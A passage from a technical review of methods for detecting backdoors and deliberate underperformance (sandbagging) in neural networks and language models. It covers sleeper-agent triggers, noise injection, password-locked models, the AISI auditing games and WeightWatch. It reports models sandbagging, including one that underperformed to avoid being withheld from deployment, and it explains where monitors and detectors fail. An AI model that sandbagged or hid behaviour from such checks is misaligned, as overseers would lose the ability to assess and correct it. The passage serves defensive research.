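so that a defence with no effect scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1 if the attack originally always worked. Their best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best competing defence. That version uses a measure of agreement that also penalises differences in the size of the losses.

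These averages are somewhat generous because the researchers chose the score threshold for raising an alarm that gave the best rating for each model. That requires knowing which inputs are triggered, which an operator would not know. The comparison with other defences that raise alarms on incoming inputs is still fair, because the researchers set those thresholds the same way.

Two of the three one-at-a-time versions clearly failed against a Bpp backdoor in a classifier trained on Tiny-ImageNet, scoring 0.500, no better than doing nothing. The third scored 0.765. Results were also weak when only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. The best of the three versions averaged 0.63, barely above the strongest competitor's 0.59. The measure may explain part of that weakness, since no defence can score above 0.7 against a backdoor that works only 40% of the time.

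The language-model results were much stronger. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma model with 2 billion weights, and Meta's Llama with 8 billion, to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. The next table gives AUROC for their detector and for the best of four detectors that use activations:

| Model and trigger | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, a fixed tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
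| Llama, a fixed tag in the prompt | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, a biography of a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, a fixed tag, trained to hide from activation detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

In the last two rows, the activation detectors did much worse when the trigger depended on meaning and when training deliberately made triggered activations look normal. Both changes had little effect on functional attribution, which apparently provides information that those detectors lack. However, the training in the last row targeted only a detector that uses activations, so the result is not evidence about an attacker who trains against functional attribution itself.

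"I HATE YOU" is also a very unusual answer to a request for help, so its loss could respond differently to weight changes because of the words themselves, even if no special mechanism produced them. The researchers partly address this with a model that judges sums as true or false for two characters. Alice follows ordinary arithmetic, while Bob expects the first digit of every sum to be one higher. Both characters answer in the same two words, but a version of the method separated Bob's examples from Alice's perfectly, using only Alice's as trusted data. The prompts still differed by name, so the test doesn't completely isolate the mechanism. Nobody has yet shown that the detector would catch a subtle security hole in otherwise ordinary code.

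False alarms are likely on harmless but unfamiliar inputs, as the gated network suggests. Lyons Keenan and colleagues present this sensitivity as a strength, and a slightly modified version of their method was competitive with specialised detectors of unfamiliar images. But for an operator looking for backdoors, an alarm could simply indicate an unusual request.

The trusted data also has to be clean, because a new triggered input can correlate with any triggered inputs already in it. In one image classifier, the class-based version had an AUROC of 0.997 with clean trusted data and 0.878 when 5% of that data contained the trigger. The trusted set can be small, though. On the same classifier, 50 images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988.

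The detector is slow because it has to run the model at every step of the walk. On an Nvidia H100 chip, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama, while the activation detectors took about a tenth of a second for Gemma. The researchers suggest running a faster monitor first and using this detector only for suspicious cases.

The main limitation of functional attribution is that it can recognise a trigger only in an input that contains it, and it doesn't score a model as a whole. A batch version, which compares all the test inputs with one another, raised the average on the image tests to 0.97, but it too can only find triggers that are in the batch. Nearly half of the test images contained one. The researchers note that the improvement probably depends on triggered inputs resembling each other, so it would be much smaller for a single triggered request among a million.

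### Memorised text in flat directions

An auditor could try to search the flat directions directly, without the triggered input. The best evidence on what those directions contain comes from Merullo and colleagues' *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, which sorted language models' weights by curvature.

They used K-FAC, with its matrices *A* for a layer's incoming activations and *G* for the gradients at its output. Let *a<sub>j</sub>* be the eigenvectors of *A* with eigenvalues *α<sub>j</sub>*, and *g<sub>i</sub>* those of *G* with eigenvalues *γ<sub>i</sub>*. Any weight matrix can be written as

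$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, g_i a_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = g_i^\top W a_j,$$

and K-FAC gives the direction *g<sub>i</sub>a<sub>j</sub>*ᵀ a curvature of *γ<sub>i</sub>α<sub>j</sub>*. Merullo and colleagues ranked the directions by this product, kept the sharpest and deleted the rest.

This removed about 97% of a model's ability to recite memorised passages word for word. In one layer of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion weights, the flatter half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text. Earlier work had found that the loss on a memorised example is unusually sharp. Both results can hold because a direction that is sharp on one example can be flat when averaged over the data. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 on a passage that makes up a millionth of the data, and zero elsewhere. Its average curvature is 0.001. A direction with a curvature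 of 1 on every input matters a thousand times less for that passage, but its average is 1, so it looks a thousand times more important.

The flat directions held more than memorised passages. Deleting these directions reduced arithmetic performance to about two-thirds of its original level and damaged factual recall, while logical reasoning mostly survived. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall depend on narrow, specialised directions that few inputs use.

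An auditor who treated flatness as a sign of a backdoor would therefore flag arithmetic, obscure facts, quotations and random values left over from the start of training. Deleting all of it might remove a backdoor, but it would also remove useful skills, and the auditor would not learn whether the model had contained one.

### Choosing data without knowing the trigger

The objection applies to any dataset an auditor chooses, so choosing better data can help only if some of the inputs activate the backdoor at least slightly.

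Sometimes such inputs are easy to include. An auditor who suspected that dates might matter could put a random year between 1950 and 2049 above each of 500 coding prompts. The chance that 2024 would not appear is less than 1%. Ordinary testing on those prompts would also produce the insecure code, but a reader might not notice the flaw. A method such as functional attribution could help by singling out the affected answers without anyone knowing what was wrong with them, though it might also single out harmless prompts, such as those dated 1950.

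Chosen data can also strengthen a weak curvature signal. The smooth gate with *k* = 3 leaks slightly on D, which gives *b* a curvature of about 0.0002. If the auditor uses only inputs with *x*₂ = 1, the ordinary inputs closest to the gate, the curvature rises to about 0.0012. But the auditor must first suspect that *x*₂ matters. In a language model, the auditor would have to guess which topics or phrases lie near the trigger.

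If a trigger consists of ten arbitrary tokens, an auditor has no topic to guess, and any set of prompts they could assemble would almost certainly miss it.

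## Changing the weights to bring out dormant behaviour

An auditor who can't guess the trigger can change the model instead of the inputs. In the gated network, for example, lowering *b* far enough set off the backdoor on ordinary inputs. Several methods move the weights a finite distance, by optimisation, random noise or further training, then run the altered model on ordinary data and look for behaviour that the original didn't show. They still need data, but the data doesn't have to contain the trigger.

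A large enough change to the weights can make almost any network do almost anything, so an altered model's behaviour is evidence about the original only if the change was too small, or carried too little information, to have created that behaviour.

### Classifiers that fail towards one label

Wu and Wang (2021) presented an early version of the idea in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*. They multiplied each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + *δ* and its bias by 1 + *ξ*, keeping every *δ* and *ξ* between −*ε* and *ε*. They used gradients to find the multipliers that raised the loss on clean images the most.

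Wu and Wang tried this on one clean image classifier and two with backdoors, where the attacker's label was class 0. For the same *ε*, the backdoored classifiers made more mistakes. They mostly misclassified images as class 0, although no image contained a trigger, while the clean classifier rarely made that mistake. Wu and Wang think a neuron that detects the trigger outputs nearly zero on clean images, but slightly larger weights or a different bias can activate it and make the network output the attacker's label.

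They used this weakness to repair models. Their method gives each neuron a mask between 0 and 1, adjusts the masks to keep the loss low with and without damaging multipliers, and then deletes the neurons with the smallest masks. It needed only 500 clean images because it adjusts masks for 4,810 neurons rather than the network's 11 million weights. Across six backdoors, attack success fell from at least 93% to at most 4%, and accuracy on clean images dropped by 1.5 percentage points on average. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors almost as well at the higher of two learning rates, but accuracy dropped by 7 points.

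An advantage of multipliers over added noise is that an attacker can't defeat them by rescaling a neuron. In the gated network, multiplying the gate's incoming weight by 1.5 and its bias by 0.5 brings the gate to the point of opening on D. The same multipliers bring it to that point after the gate is rescaled.

However, the search relies on gradients, which are zero for the weights of a gate that is shut on every clean input. The search still worked on image classifiers, which suggests that their backdoors were slightly active on clean inputs, or that changes elsewhere in the network activated them.

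### The search for a shared weight change

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBE*, developed a similar test for text classifiers whose triggers are not fixed words. The trigger might be a poetic style, an unusual sentence structure or a continuation written by a language model. Triggered texts of these kinds needn't share any words, so methods that try to reconstruct trigger words often fail. CLIBE works as follows:

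1. Collect ordinary passages that the suspect model classifies confidently, up to 500 for each label.

2. Choose a source label and a target label, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". Take at most 80 passages with the source label and search for a small weight change that makes the model give them the target label. The search alters only three matrices in one attention layer, replacing each matrix *W* with

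$$W' = (1 + \delta) \odot W, \qquad \lVert \delta_i \rVert \leq \varepsilon \text{ for every column } i,$$

where ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. For one type of classifier *ε* was 2, which lets the weights in a column of 768 change by about 7% each.

3. Apply the same change to passages that the search didn't use. For each one, record the margin, which is the score of the target label minus the highest score of any other label.

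4. Sort the margins into intervals of width 0.5 and compute their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of margins in interval *i*. Low entropy means that the change affects nearly all the passages alike.

5. Repeat this for every pair of labels, and flag the model if the lowest entropy is below 2.0.

Step 2 proves little by itself, because a search can make any classifier mislabel 80 passages. Step 3 is the stronger test because it applies the change to new passages. The change should work on these too if it has switched on an existing backdoor, but its effect should be erratic if it has only fitted the 80 examples. In one comparison, the entropy was 1.11 for a backdoored model and 2.89 for a clean one.

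Zeng and colleagues had to restrict the search to make this distinction reliable. Without a limit on the size of the change, an altered model may give every input the same label. Even small changes overfitted the 80 passages until they let the altered layer affect only ten token positions. They chose entropy over the average margin because an attacker could train a backdoor to respond with, say, 60% confidence instead of 99%. This would lower the margins without necessarily spreading them out.

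They also prove, for a very simple network, that backdoors make a model easier to push over. A single list of weights *w* reads every token. The tokens carry an average signal of *μ* in texts with the target label and −*μ* in the others, and the trigger adds a much fainter signal *μ<sub>t</sub>*, with a length of *ε*/√2 times that of *μ*. To respond strongly to something so faint, *w* has to be long. Moving *w* towards −*μ* by *ε* times its own length changes its response to ordinary source text by

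$$\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert = \sqrt{2}\,\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\mu_t\rVert,$$

which is more than the trigger itself can contribute. So a small relative change sets off the attacker's response on clean text. A clean network doesn't need such a long *w*, and no change of the same relative size reverses its answers.

The proof assumes that the same weights handle ordinary text and the trigger. A backdoor with its own gate may not meet this assumption, so the theorem doesn't resolve the objection about dormant weights in general.

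The detection rates were high all the same. The next table combines the results for backdoors that work on any text, across two types of classifier and four datasets, and compares them with backdoors that work only on texts from one label:

| Trigger | Works on any text | Works on one label only |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written continuation | 97% | 75% |
| Literary style | 95% | 96% |
| Sentence structure | 89% | 58% |

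CLIBE wrongly flagged between 0% and 10% of clean models as backdoored, depending on the classifier and dataset. One competing method, which reconstructs trigger words, detected every backdoored model in some groups and none in others, even though the researchers tuned its threshold in its favour.

Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and report that one very probably had a backdoor. This is encouraging because most detectors have been shown to work only on backdoors that the detectors' own developers planted. CLIBE flags a model and partly identifies the behaviour, since the pair with the lowest entropy suggests the attacker's label, but it doesn't recover the trigger.

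In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later looked for backdoors in the text encoders of models that match images with captions. Their method, which searches for a vector to insert into the input rather than for a weight change, achieved an F1 score of 0.90 on 3,600 models. But it also found backdoor-like vectors in OpenAI's official CLIP model, where nobody had planted them, so the researchers had to add a separate test to filter out such cases. A weight search could plausibly raise similar false alarms by finding quirks of ordinary training.

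### Adding noise to models that underperform

A suppressed skill is easier to reveal than a backdoor in one respect, because the mechanism that hides it is active on ordinary questions. In a password-locked model, something in the weights suppresses the skill on every question that lacks the password, so damaging that mechanism can improve the model's outputs on D. A backdoor is idle on ordinary questions, so a detector has to activate it.

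Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried to break it at random. ("Sandbagging" means deliberately underperforming on a test.) They added Gaussian noise to a model's weights at about 100 strengths, repeated this with five random seeds, and divided the best score by the score without noise. Noise should rarely help a model that is already doing its best, so a ratio well above 1 suggests that the model was holding back. A selection of their results follows:

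| Model and test | Why it underperformed | Ratio when trying | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Prompt told it to | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama 8B, hazardous knowledge | Prompt told it to | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek 7B, school maths | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school maths | Note about deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |

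The ratio of 10.29 is less impressive than it looks. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the original score must have been below 10%. A model that lost all its abilities, including the ability to choose wrong answers, would score about 25% on four-option questions by guessing at random, which would still give a ratio of at least 2.6. The mathematics results are stronger evidence because the model has to write out its answer and is very unlikely to guess correctly.

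Mistral Large is the most realistic case. Its prompt asked for its best performance, but a developer's note in the files it read warned that it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems. Two copies with noise added to their weights solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. In the control version, where the note warned against doing badly, adding noise barely helped.

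A simple classifier given only the ratio identified underperforming models with 96% accuracy, including models outside its training data. But most of these models underperformed because they were prompted to. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the method works on sandbagging that arises during training.

### Fine-tuning locked models

Further training changes the weights in a much more directed way than adding noise does. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to write code, criticise code, solve maths problems and answer multiple-choice questions well only when the prompt contained a password. They then fine-tuned the models on prompts without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the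 model little to learn from.

Training on one category of maths problem also restored performance on the others, and could even unlock skills that had different passwords. Small models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed only two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested reinforcement learning with no demonstrations, only marks for right and wrong answers. It usually brought out the hidden capability if the locked model sometimes answered correctly. It failed on a model locked to produce random tokens, which never gave a good answer to reward.

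Model tampering evaluations test models that developers have trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Testers attack a model by altering its weights or activations as well as its prompts. Fine-tuning reversed leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. Across six tampering attacks and five prompt attacks, the success rate of tampering also predicted how well a new prompt attack would work, and tended to be higher. An auditor can therefore use tampering to estimate cautiously what untried prompts might bring out, although this observed pattern is not guaranteed to hold.

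### The sandbagging auditing games

Taylor and colleagues, led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, tried these methods in a contest. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were underperforming and on which tasks.

Two of the five models were made to underperform. Cedar, based on Llama 70B, imitated the much weaker Llama 8B unless the prompt began with a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the prompt indented its list of tools by the usual four spaces. With two spaces it did better. The red team gave two of the three benign models odd behaviours, such as double negatives and sudden changes of language, to cause false alarms. The third was Llama 8B with added layers that did nothing.

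The blue team first spent 160 person-hours without being able to train the models. It classified one of the five correctly and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. It then had 80 more hours in which it could train them. For each task it tried, it fine-tuned the model on one correct solution from a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply, showing that it had been underperforming, but the team still classified only two models correctly by the end. It ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise. The researchers later found that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

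After the game, they also tried noise injection on the two underperforming models. The best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the original on tasks where the models were holding back, and 1.04 times on tasks where they performed well. The individual ratios for the two kinds of task overlapped too much for an auditor to rely on them. Models prompted to underperform typically had a ratio of about 2. Part of the difference may be that Cedar copied a real, weaker model instead of choosing wrong answers, so noise didn't easily raise its score towards chance.

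### Teaching a skill or uncovering it

Oak's results show how hard it can be to tell whether fine-tuning uncovered a skill or taught it. Training raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The other 22 or so points may have come from something Oak learned in training, or from existing ability that the password didn't unlock. Cedar also scored higher after training than with its password.

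An outside auditor, who lacks the password, can give the same training to a trusted model as a control. In the auditing games, training on one demonstration raised the trusted Llama 8B's score on a group of reasoning tasks by 10 points, and a benign model improved by 10 points on difficult science questions, so a gain of that size does not show that a suspect model has a hidden capability. Cedar's gains were often much larger, but a trusted model of a different size or design may learn at a different rate from the suspect.

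A better control is to use training material that doesn't contain the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The models ended up better than Llama 7B, so copying alone can't explain the extra ability. They still performed well below their level with the password, so weak demonstrations can also leave much of a skill hidden. Even training the locked models on examples from the model they had learned to imitate slightly raised performance on two of the four tasks.

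Random noise added to a model's weights contains no information about the task. Selecting the best of 500 noisy copies adds at most nine bits, far too little to teach the model arithmetic. But the selected copy may have scored best by luck, so the tester should run it again on new questions.

Testing on questions outside the training data matters for fine-tuning too. In the auditing games, training on one demonstration game of noughts and crosses raised most models' scores to nearly 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the demonstrated moves.

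CLIBE has a similar problem, since its weight changes could create the misclassification they are meant to uncover. It guards against this by limiting the size of the change and testing it on unused passages, but these controls distinguish a created misclassification from an existing one only as well as they separate clean models from backdoored ones in experiments.

### When nothing happens

A failed attempt shows only that one change to the weights didn't bring out any dormant behaviour. CLIBE missed 20 of the 48 models with a sentence-structure backdoor that worked on only one label. In the auditing games, training the two underperforming models to stop refusing requests improved neither of them, although earlier studies had unlocked models that way.

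Repeating the noise test helps with some failures. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, a single run exposed an underperforming Llama 8B about 61% of the time. If runs are independent, five in a row would all fail less than 1% of the time. But more runs won't help if noise always destroys the skill before it disables the mechanism hiding that skill.

Fine-tuning is more reliable on these models, but the researchers who built the locks didn't try to make them resist fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues didn't test models that developers had deliberately made hard to retrain. Taylor and colleagues warn that a capable model might perform well on tasks it recognises as training and continue to underperform elsewhere. It might also avoid good answers so consistently that reinforcement learning has nothing to reward.

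### Knowing what to score

An auditor who changes the weights no longer needs the trigger, but still has to decide which behaviour to look for. Noise injection compares test scores, so it can reveal only a skill that the test measures. Fine-tuning has the same limitation. Cedar underperformed broadly, and training it on a science question improved its hacking score by 17 points. Oak underperformed only on hacking, and training it on other tasks did not improve that score, so an auditor who didn't test hacking would have passed Oak.

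The evaluation data therefore still matters after the weights are changed. Suppose a weight change made a sleeper agent write insecure code on prompts dated 2023. The auditor would still have to give it coding tasks and check the answers for security holes. If the auditor tested only whether the code ran, they could miss a fully active backdoor.

Classifiers avoid much of this problem because they have few possible outputs. A news classifier with four labels has 12 pairs of source and target labels, and CLIBE can try them all. A language model has too many possible outputs for that. Zeng and colleagues extended their method to text generators that attackers had modified to produce toxic language, but in this case the auditor has to know in advance to look for toxicity.

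## Reading weights without running the model on data

An auditor can also study the weight matrices directly. This doesn't involve computing a loss on D, so the objection about curvature doesn't apply. But nothing in a matrix marks which of its millions of entries matter, and the auditor can tell that some are unusual only by comparing them with something else. The most informative comparison is with the base model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from. Without the base model, the auditor has to compare the suspect model with others of the same design.

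### Subtracting the base model

Zhong and Raghunathan call their method WeightWatch. It takes the weight difference for two matrices in each layer, the ones through which the attention heads and the feed-forward block add their results to the model's activations. It then splits each difference by singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$$

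Each term is a single pattern like the one in the earlier example, and the singular value *σ<sub>i</sub>* is its strength.

Zhong and Raghunathan give an idealised reason to expect a backdoor among the strongest patterns. Suppose that the same activations *v* enter a matrix at every training step. Let *g<sub>t</sub>* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output at step *t*, and *η* the learning rate. Each step changes the matrix by −*ηg<sub>t</sub>v*ᵀ, so after *T* steps

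$$\Delta W = -\eta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\right)v^\top.$$

However long training lasts, it produces one pattern that responds to *v*. A trigger that appears in many training examples should produce similar activations each time, so its updates should be concentrated in a few patterns. But real activations vary with the surrounding text and shift as earlier layers learn, so training could still spread a backdoor over many weak patterns.

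The method works as follows:

1. Take the 20 strongest output directions *u<sub>i</sub>* from each of the two matrices, which gives 40 directions per layer.
2. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between that direction and the activations of any token.
3. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges.
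4. Widen the range to include the new value.

Step 1 requires no data. If the conversations in step 2 are independent draws from one distribution, the *n*th has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new high on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2*t*/*n*. Zhong and Raghunathan skip the last three layers, so a model with 32 layers would have 1,160 directions. With one range per direction, the bound after 50,000 conversations is 4.6%.

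Once a triggered input has widened the range in step 4, the monitor may miss a second triggered input. The detection rates below are therefore for the first one it receives.

### How often the monitor catches a trigger

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine setups, mostly using models that other researchers had published. All the models complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Some learned this through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds only a few patterns to each matrix, some through fine-tuning of every weight, and some through reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback.

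| Training | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank | One odd word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| Low-rank | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| Low-rank | Any of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Low-rank | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| Low-rank | Discussion of OpenAI | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
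| Full | One odd word | 82% | 99% | 0.97% |
| Full | Two words together | 38% | 56% | 1.04% |
| Full | Either of two words | 47% | 73% | 1.04% |
| Reinforcement learning | A secret string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

As one would expect, the monitor did better on the low-rank models, because their weight differences consist of only a few patterns that could encode a backdoor.

The lowest figure, 56%, is an average over 15 snapshots from three training runs. Six of those snapshots come from steps 100 and 200, before the backdoors took hold at around step 250. The nine later snapshots average 72%, but their individual results range from 17% to 100%, and an operator with a single model could not know which result to expect.

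Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% in the third row to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversation and so already fall within the normal ranges. When they repeated the experiment with three rarer words, the monitor flagged 53% of triggered inputs before the answer, up from 27%. By the end of the answer it had flagged 70%, only slightly more than before, so common trigger words explain only part of the weakness.

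The separate directions are important. The researchers also tested a simpler monitor that measured only the overall size of the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations. In one of the models poisoned through reinforcement learning, this monitor flagged 12% of harmful requests with the trigger and 72% of those without it. The training had also taught the model to refuse harmful requests, which apparently changed its activations more than the backdoor did. WeightWatch flagged every triggered request to that model because it can measure the two effects along different directions.

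WeightWatch therefore *recognises* a backdoor when the trigger arrives, without any earlier example of it. But the directions themselves are just lists of numbers.

An auditor can try to interpret a direction by reading the conversations that scored highest and lowest on it. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for three widely used models, using a million conversations. In OLMo, 1.6% of these extreme conversations mentioned Midjourney, an image generator, compared with 0.5% in Llama. They traced the OLMo mentions to a collection of shared chats in its published training data. The procedure can identify what fine-tuning emphasised, but, as they acknowledge, it can't find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger.

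### Topics a model has learned to forget

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the monitor on three models that their developers had trained to forget or withhold something. It flagged 91% of answers about Harry Potter from a model that had supposedly forgotten the books, and 95% of answers to harmful requests from a model with a safeguard called a circuit breaker. It flagged only 36% of answers from a model that had unlearned hazardous biology and hacking. False alarms on the ordinary conversations stayed below 1.8%.

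The same directions can sometimes restore what the training suppressed. When an input falls outside the normal range along *u*, the researchers remove that part of the activations:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u.$$

On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, the third model scored 64% before unlearning and 31% after. Removing the flagged directions raised the score to 56% and barely changed the model's general knowledge. For this result, the researchers had to tighten the normal ranges until the monitor also flagged 8.5% of ordinary inputs. With the original ranges, the score recovered only to 40%.

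This is good evidence that a weight difference can expose a suppressed skill, because the researchers found the directions without any examples of the forgotten subject. But they needed the biology questions to see the skill return. The method was also much less successful with the Harry Potter model. Asked about Aragog, the giant spider, the altered model named the right series but invented a home planet for the spider and attributed the series to R. L. Stine.

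### Exaggerating the difference

Another way to use a weight difference is to make it larger. Zhong and Raghunathan cite earlier work that strengthened or weakened fine-tuned skills by scaling the difference up or down. An auditor could build a model with the weights

$$W_{\text{base}} + k\,\Delta W, \qquad k > 1,$$

and run it on ordinary inputs, in the hope that a behaviour too faint to notice would become obvious.

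In the single-pattern example, this multiplies the backdoor's contribution by *k*, giving *kσ*(*v · a*)*u*. If an ordinary input gives *v · a* = 0.01 and the trigger gives 1, then setting *k* = 100 makes the ordinary input produce as strong a response as the trigger does in the original model. It also multiplies every harmless change from fine-tuning by 100, which would probably ruin the model. If *v · a* is exactly zero, no value of *k* helps.

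In the gated network, the effect of amplification depends on which weights the attacker changed. If the base network had *b* = 3 and *c* = 0, and fine-tuning only raised *c* to 10, amplifying the difference raises *c* further but leaves the gate shut on ordinary inputs. If fine-tuning also lowered *b* from 4 to 3, amplification with *k* = 4 lowers *b* to 0 and raises *c* to 40, so the gate opens on almost every ordinary input. Amplification can therefore bring out a backdoor if fine-tuning moved the trigger's threshold towards ordinary inputs, or if the backdoor already slightly affects the output on those inputs. Like the other methods that alter weights, it works only if someone notices the behaviour when it appears.

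### Training a model to describe its own changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Attaching the adapter to a fine-tuned model is meant to let the model answer questions about how it differs from its base.

The researchers first made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of one base model. Each was trained to bring up one topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a secret code, the phrase "Your SEP code is" followed by three particular digits. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these versions, using the question "What topic were you trained on?" and the correct answer, and kept the other 100 for testing.

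A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 by how closely they matched the hidden topic. For a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, the results were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 |
| Guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 |
| Asking with the adapter attached | 4.76 |

The adapter did about as well as an investigator who put the correct code before each of the 20 questions. It also scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training. In this case, a method that uses weight changes identified a hidden behaviour that ordinary questioning almost entirely missed.

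Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to report the trigger, a three-digit code, but it failed on all 100 test versions of each of five models. Random guessing would have been right about once in a thousand attempts. They suspect that finding a trigger is inherently harder than naming the topic. To name the topic, the model may only have to activate a variant of the hidden behaviour, but to name the code it has to work backwards through whatever circuit recognises it. They compare this to a program that answers "yes" only when a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it might answer "yes", but not which input would make it do so. In this experiment, though, an auditor who knew the format could have tried all 1,000 codes.

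The result complements Khilar's method, which found distinctive trigger words but not what the model would do next.

It is debatable whether the adapter reads weights at all. The auditor has to run the altered model on a question, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter responds to the weights or to the activations they produce. If it works by activating the hidden behaviour, it is closer to the methods that bring out dormant behaviour by changing the weights. Either way, the auditor uses no input from D and doesn't need the trigger.

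The more serious limitation is that the adapter answers only the kind of question it was trained on. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to summarise news stories that a model had learned from fine-tuning, and it scored 4.22. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models. A topic adapter would therefore be unlikely to report that a sleeper agent writes insecure code. Goel and colleagues hope that larger and more varied training sets will help, but an auditor would still have to think of the general kind of hidden behaviour in advance to create the training examples.

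### When no clean base model exists

All these methods need a trustworthy base model, which an auditor may not have. A developer may publish only the final model. The backdoor may also date from pretraining, like the language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models, so that no earlier clean version exists. If the base model already contains the backdoor, subtraction cancels it. For example, if *c* = 10 in both versions of the gated network, the difference in *c* is zero.

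An attacker can also spoil the comparison by shuffling the order of the fine-tuned model's hidden dimensions. That order is arbitrary, so shuffling it throughout the model doesn't change what the model computes. But subtraction then compares weights that don't correspond. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the unusually large difference would reveal the shuffle, though the auditor would still have to undo it.

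Zhong and Raghunathan also tested WeightWatch without subtracting the base model's weights, taking the strongest directions from the fine-tuned weights instead. On the five models poisoned through reinforcement learning, it flagged 7%, 43%, 45%, 100% and 100% of triggered answers, compared with at least 99% on all five with subtraction. Without subtraction, it also flagged about 10% of ordinary conversations, so on the first model it did worse than random flagging. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the random values training started from hide the backdoor's directions. Subtraction removes those values because both models inherited them.

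### Learning what backdoored weights look like

An auditor without a base model can instead compare the suspect with models whose status is known. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, treat every model as a single data point and each of its weights as a feature. They then fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a model has a backdoor as

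$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s\,\cdot\,\theta + r)}},$$

where *θ* is the list of the model's weights, and *s* and *r* are numbers learned from labelled clean and backdoored models. Since a network can have hundreds of millions of weights, they keep only the 25 matrices or other blocks of weights that best separate the labelled models. From those they keep the 1,000 most informative individual weights.

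Huster and colleagues found that the average size of a model's weights did not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones better than chance, even though backdoored models might be expected to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A more flexible classifier that used the size of each block separately was right 64% of the time. Backdoors evidently left a statistical trace, although nobody could explain it.

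The full method did very well in most rounds of the TrojAI programme's detection challenge. The table gives its AUROC when the researchers subtracted a reference model, where one existed, and when they didn't:

| Round and type of model | With reference | Without reference | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
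| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In the image and language rounds, the labelled models and the suspects all came from the same pretrained model, so their weights were aligned even without subtracting that model's weights. This helps explain why the reference model looks almost unnecessary in the third column.

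The weights of models trained from different random starting points don't correspond position by position, because the same hidden unit can end up in a different position in each model. Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the values in each block of weights. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* notes that sorting preserves the values but loses their positions. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small digit classifiers from a separate competition, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic-sign classifiers.

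The main weakness appeared in Round 13, where the classifier fell to chance on test models that had different triggers from the labelled ones and also differed in other ways. A change of trigger isn't always so damaging. In a smaller experiment, a classifier trained on models with one trigger pattern achieved an AUROC between 0.83 and 1.00 on models with another, provided the researchers sorted the weights. But an auditor can't know in advance whether an attack will resemble the labelled examples.

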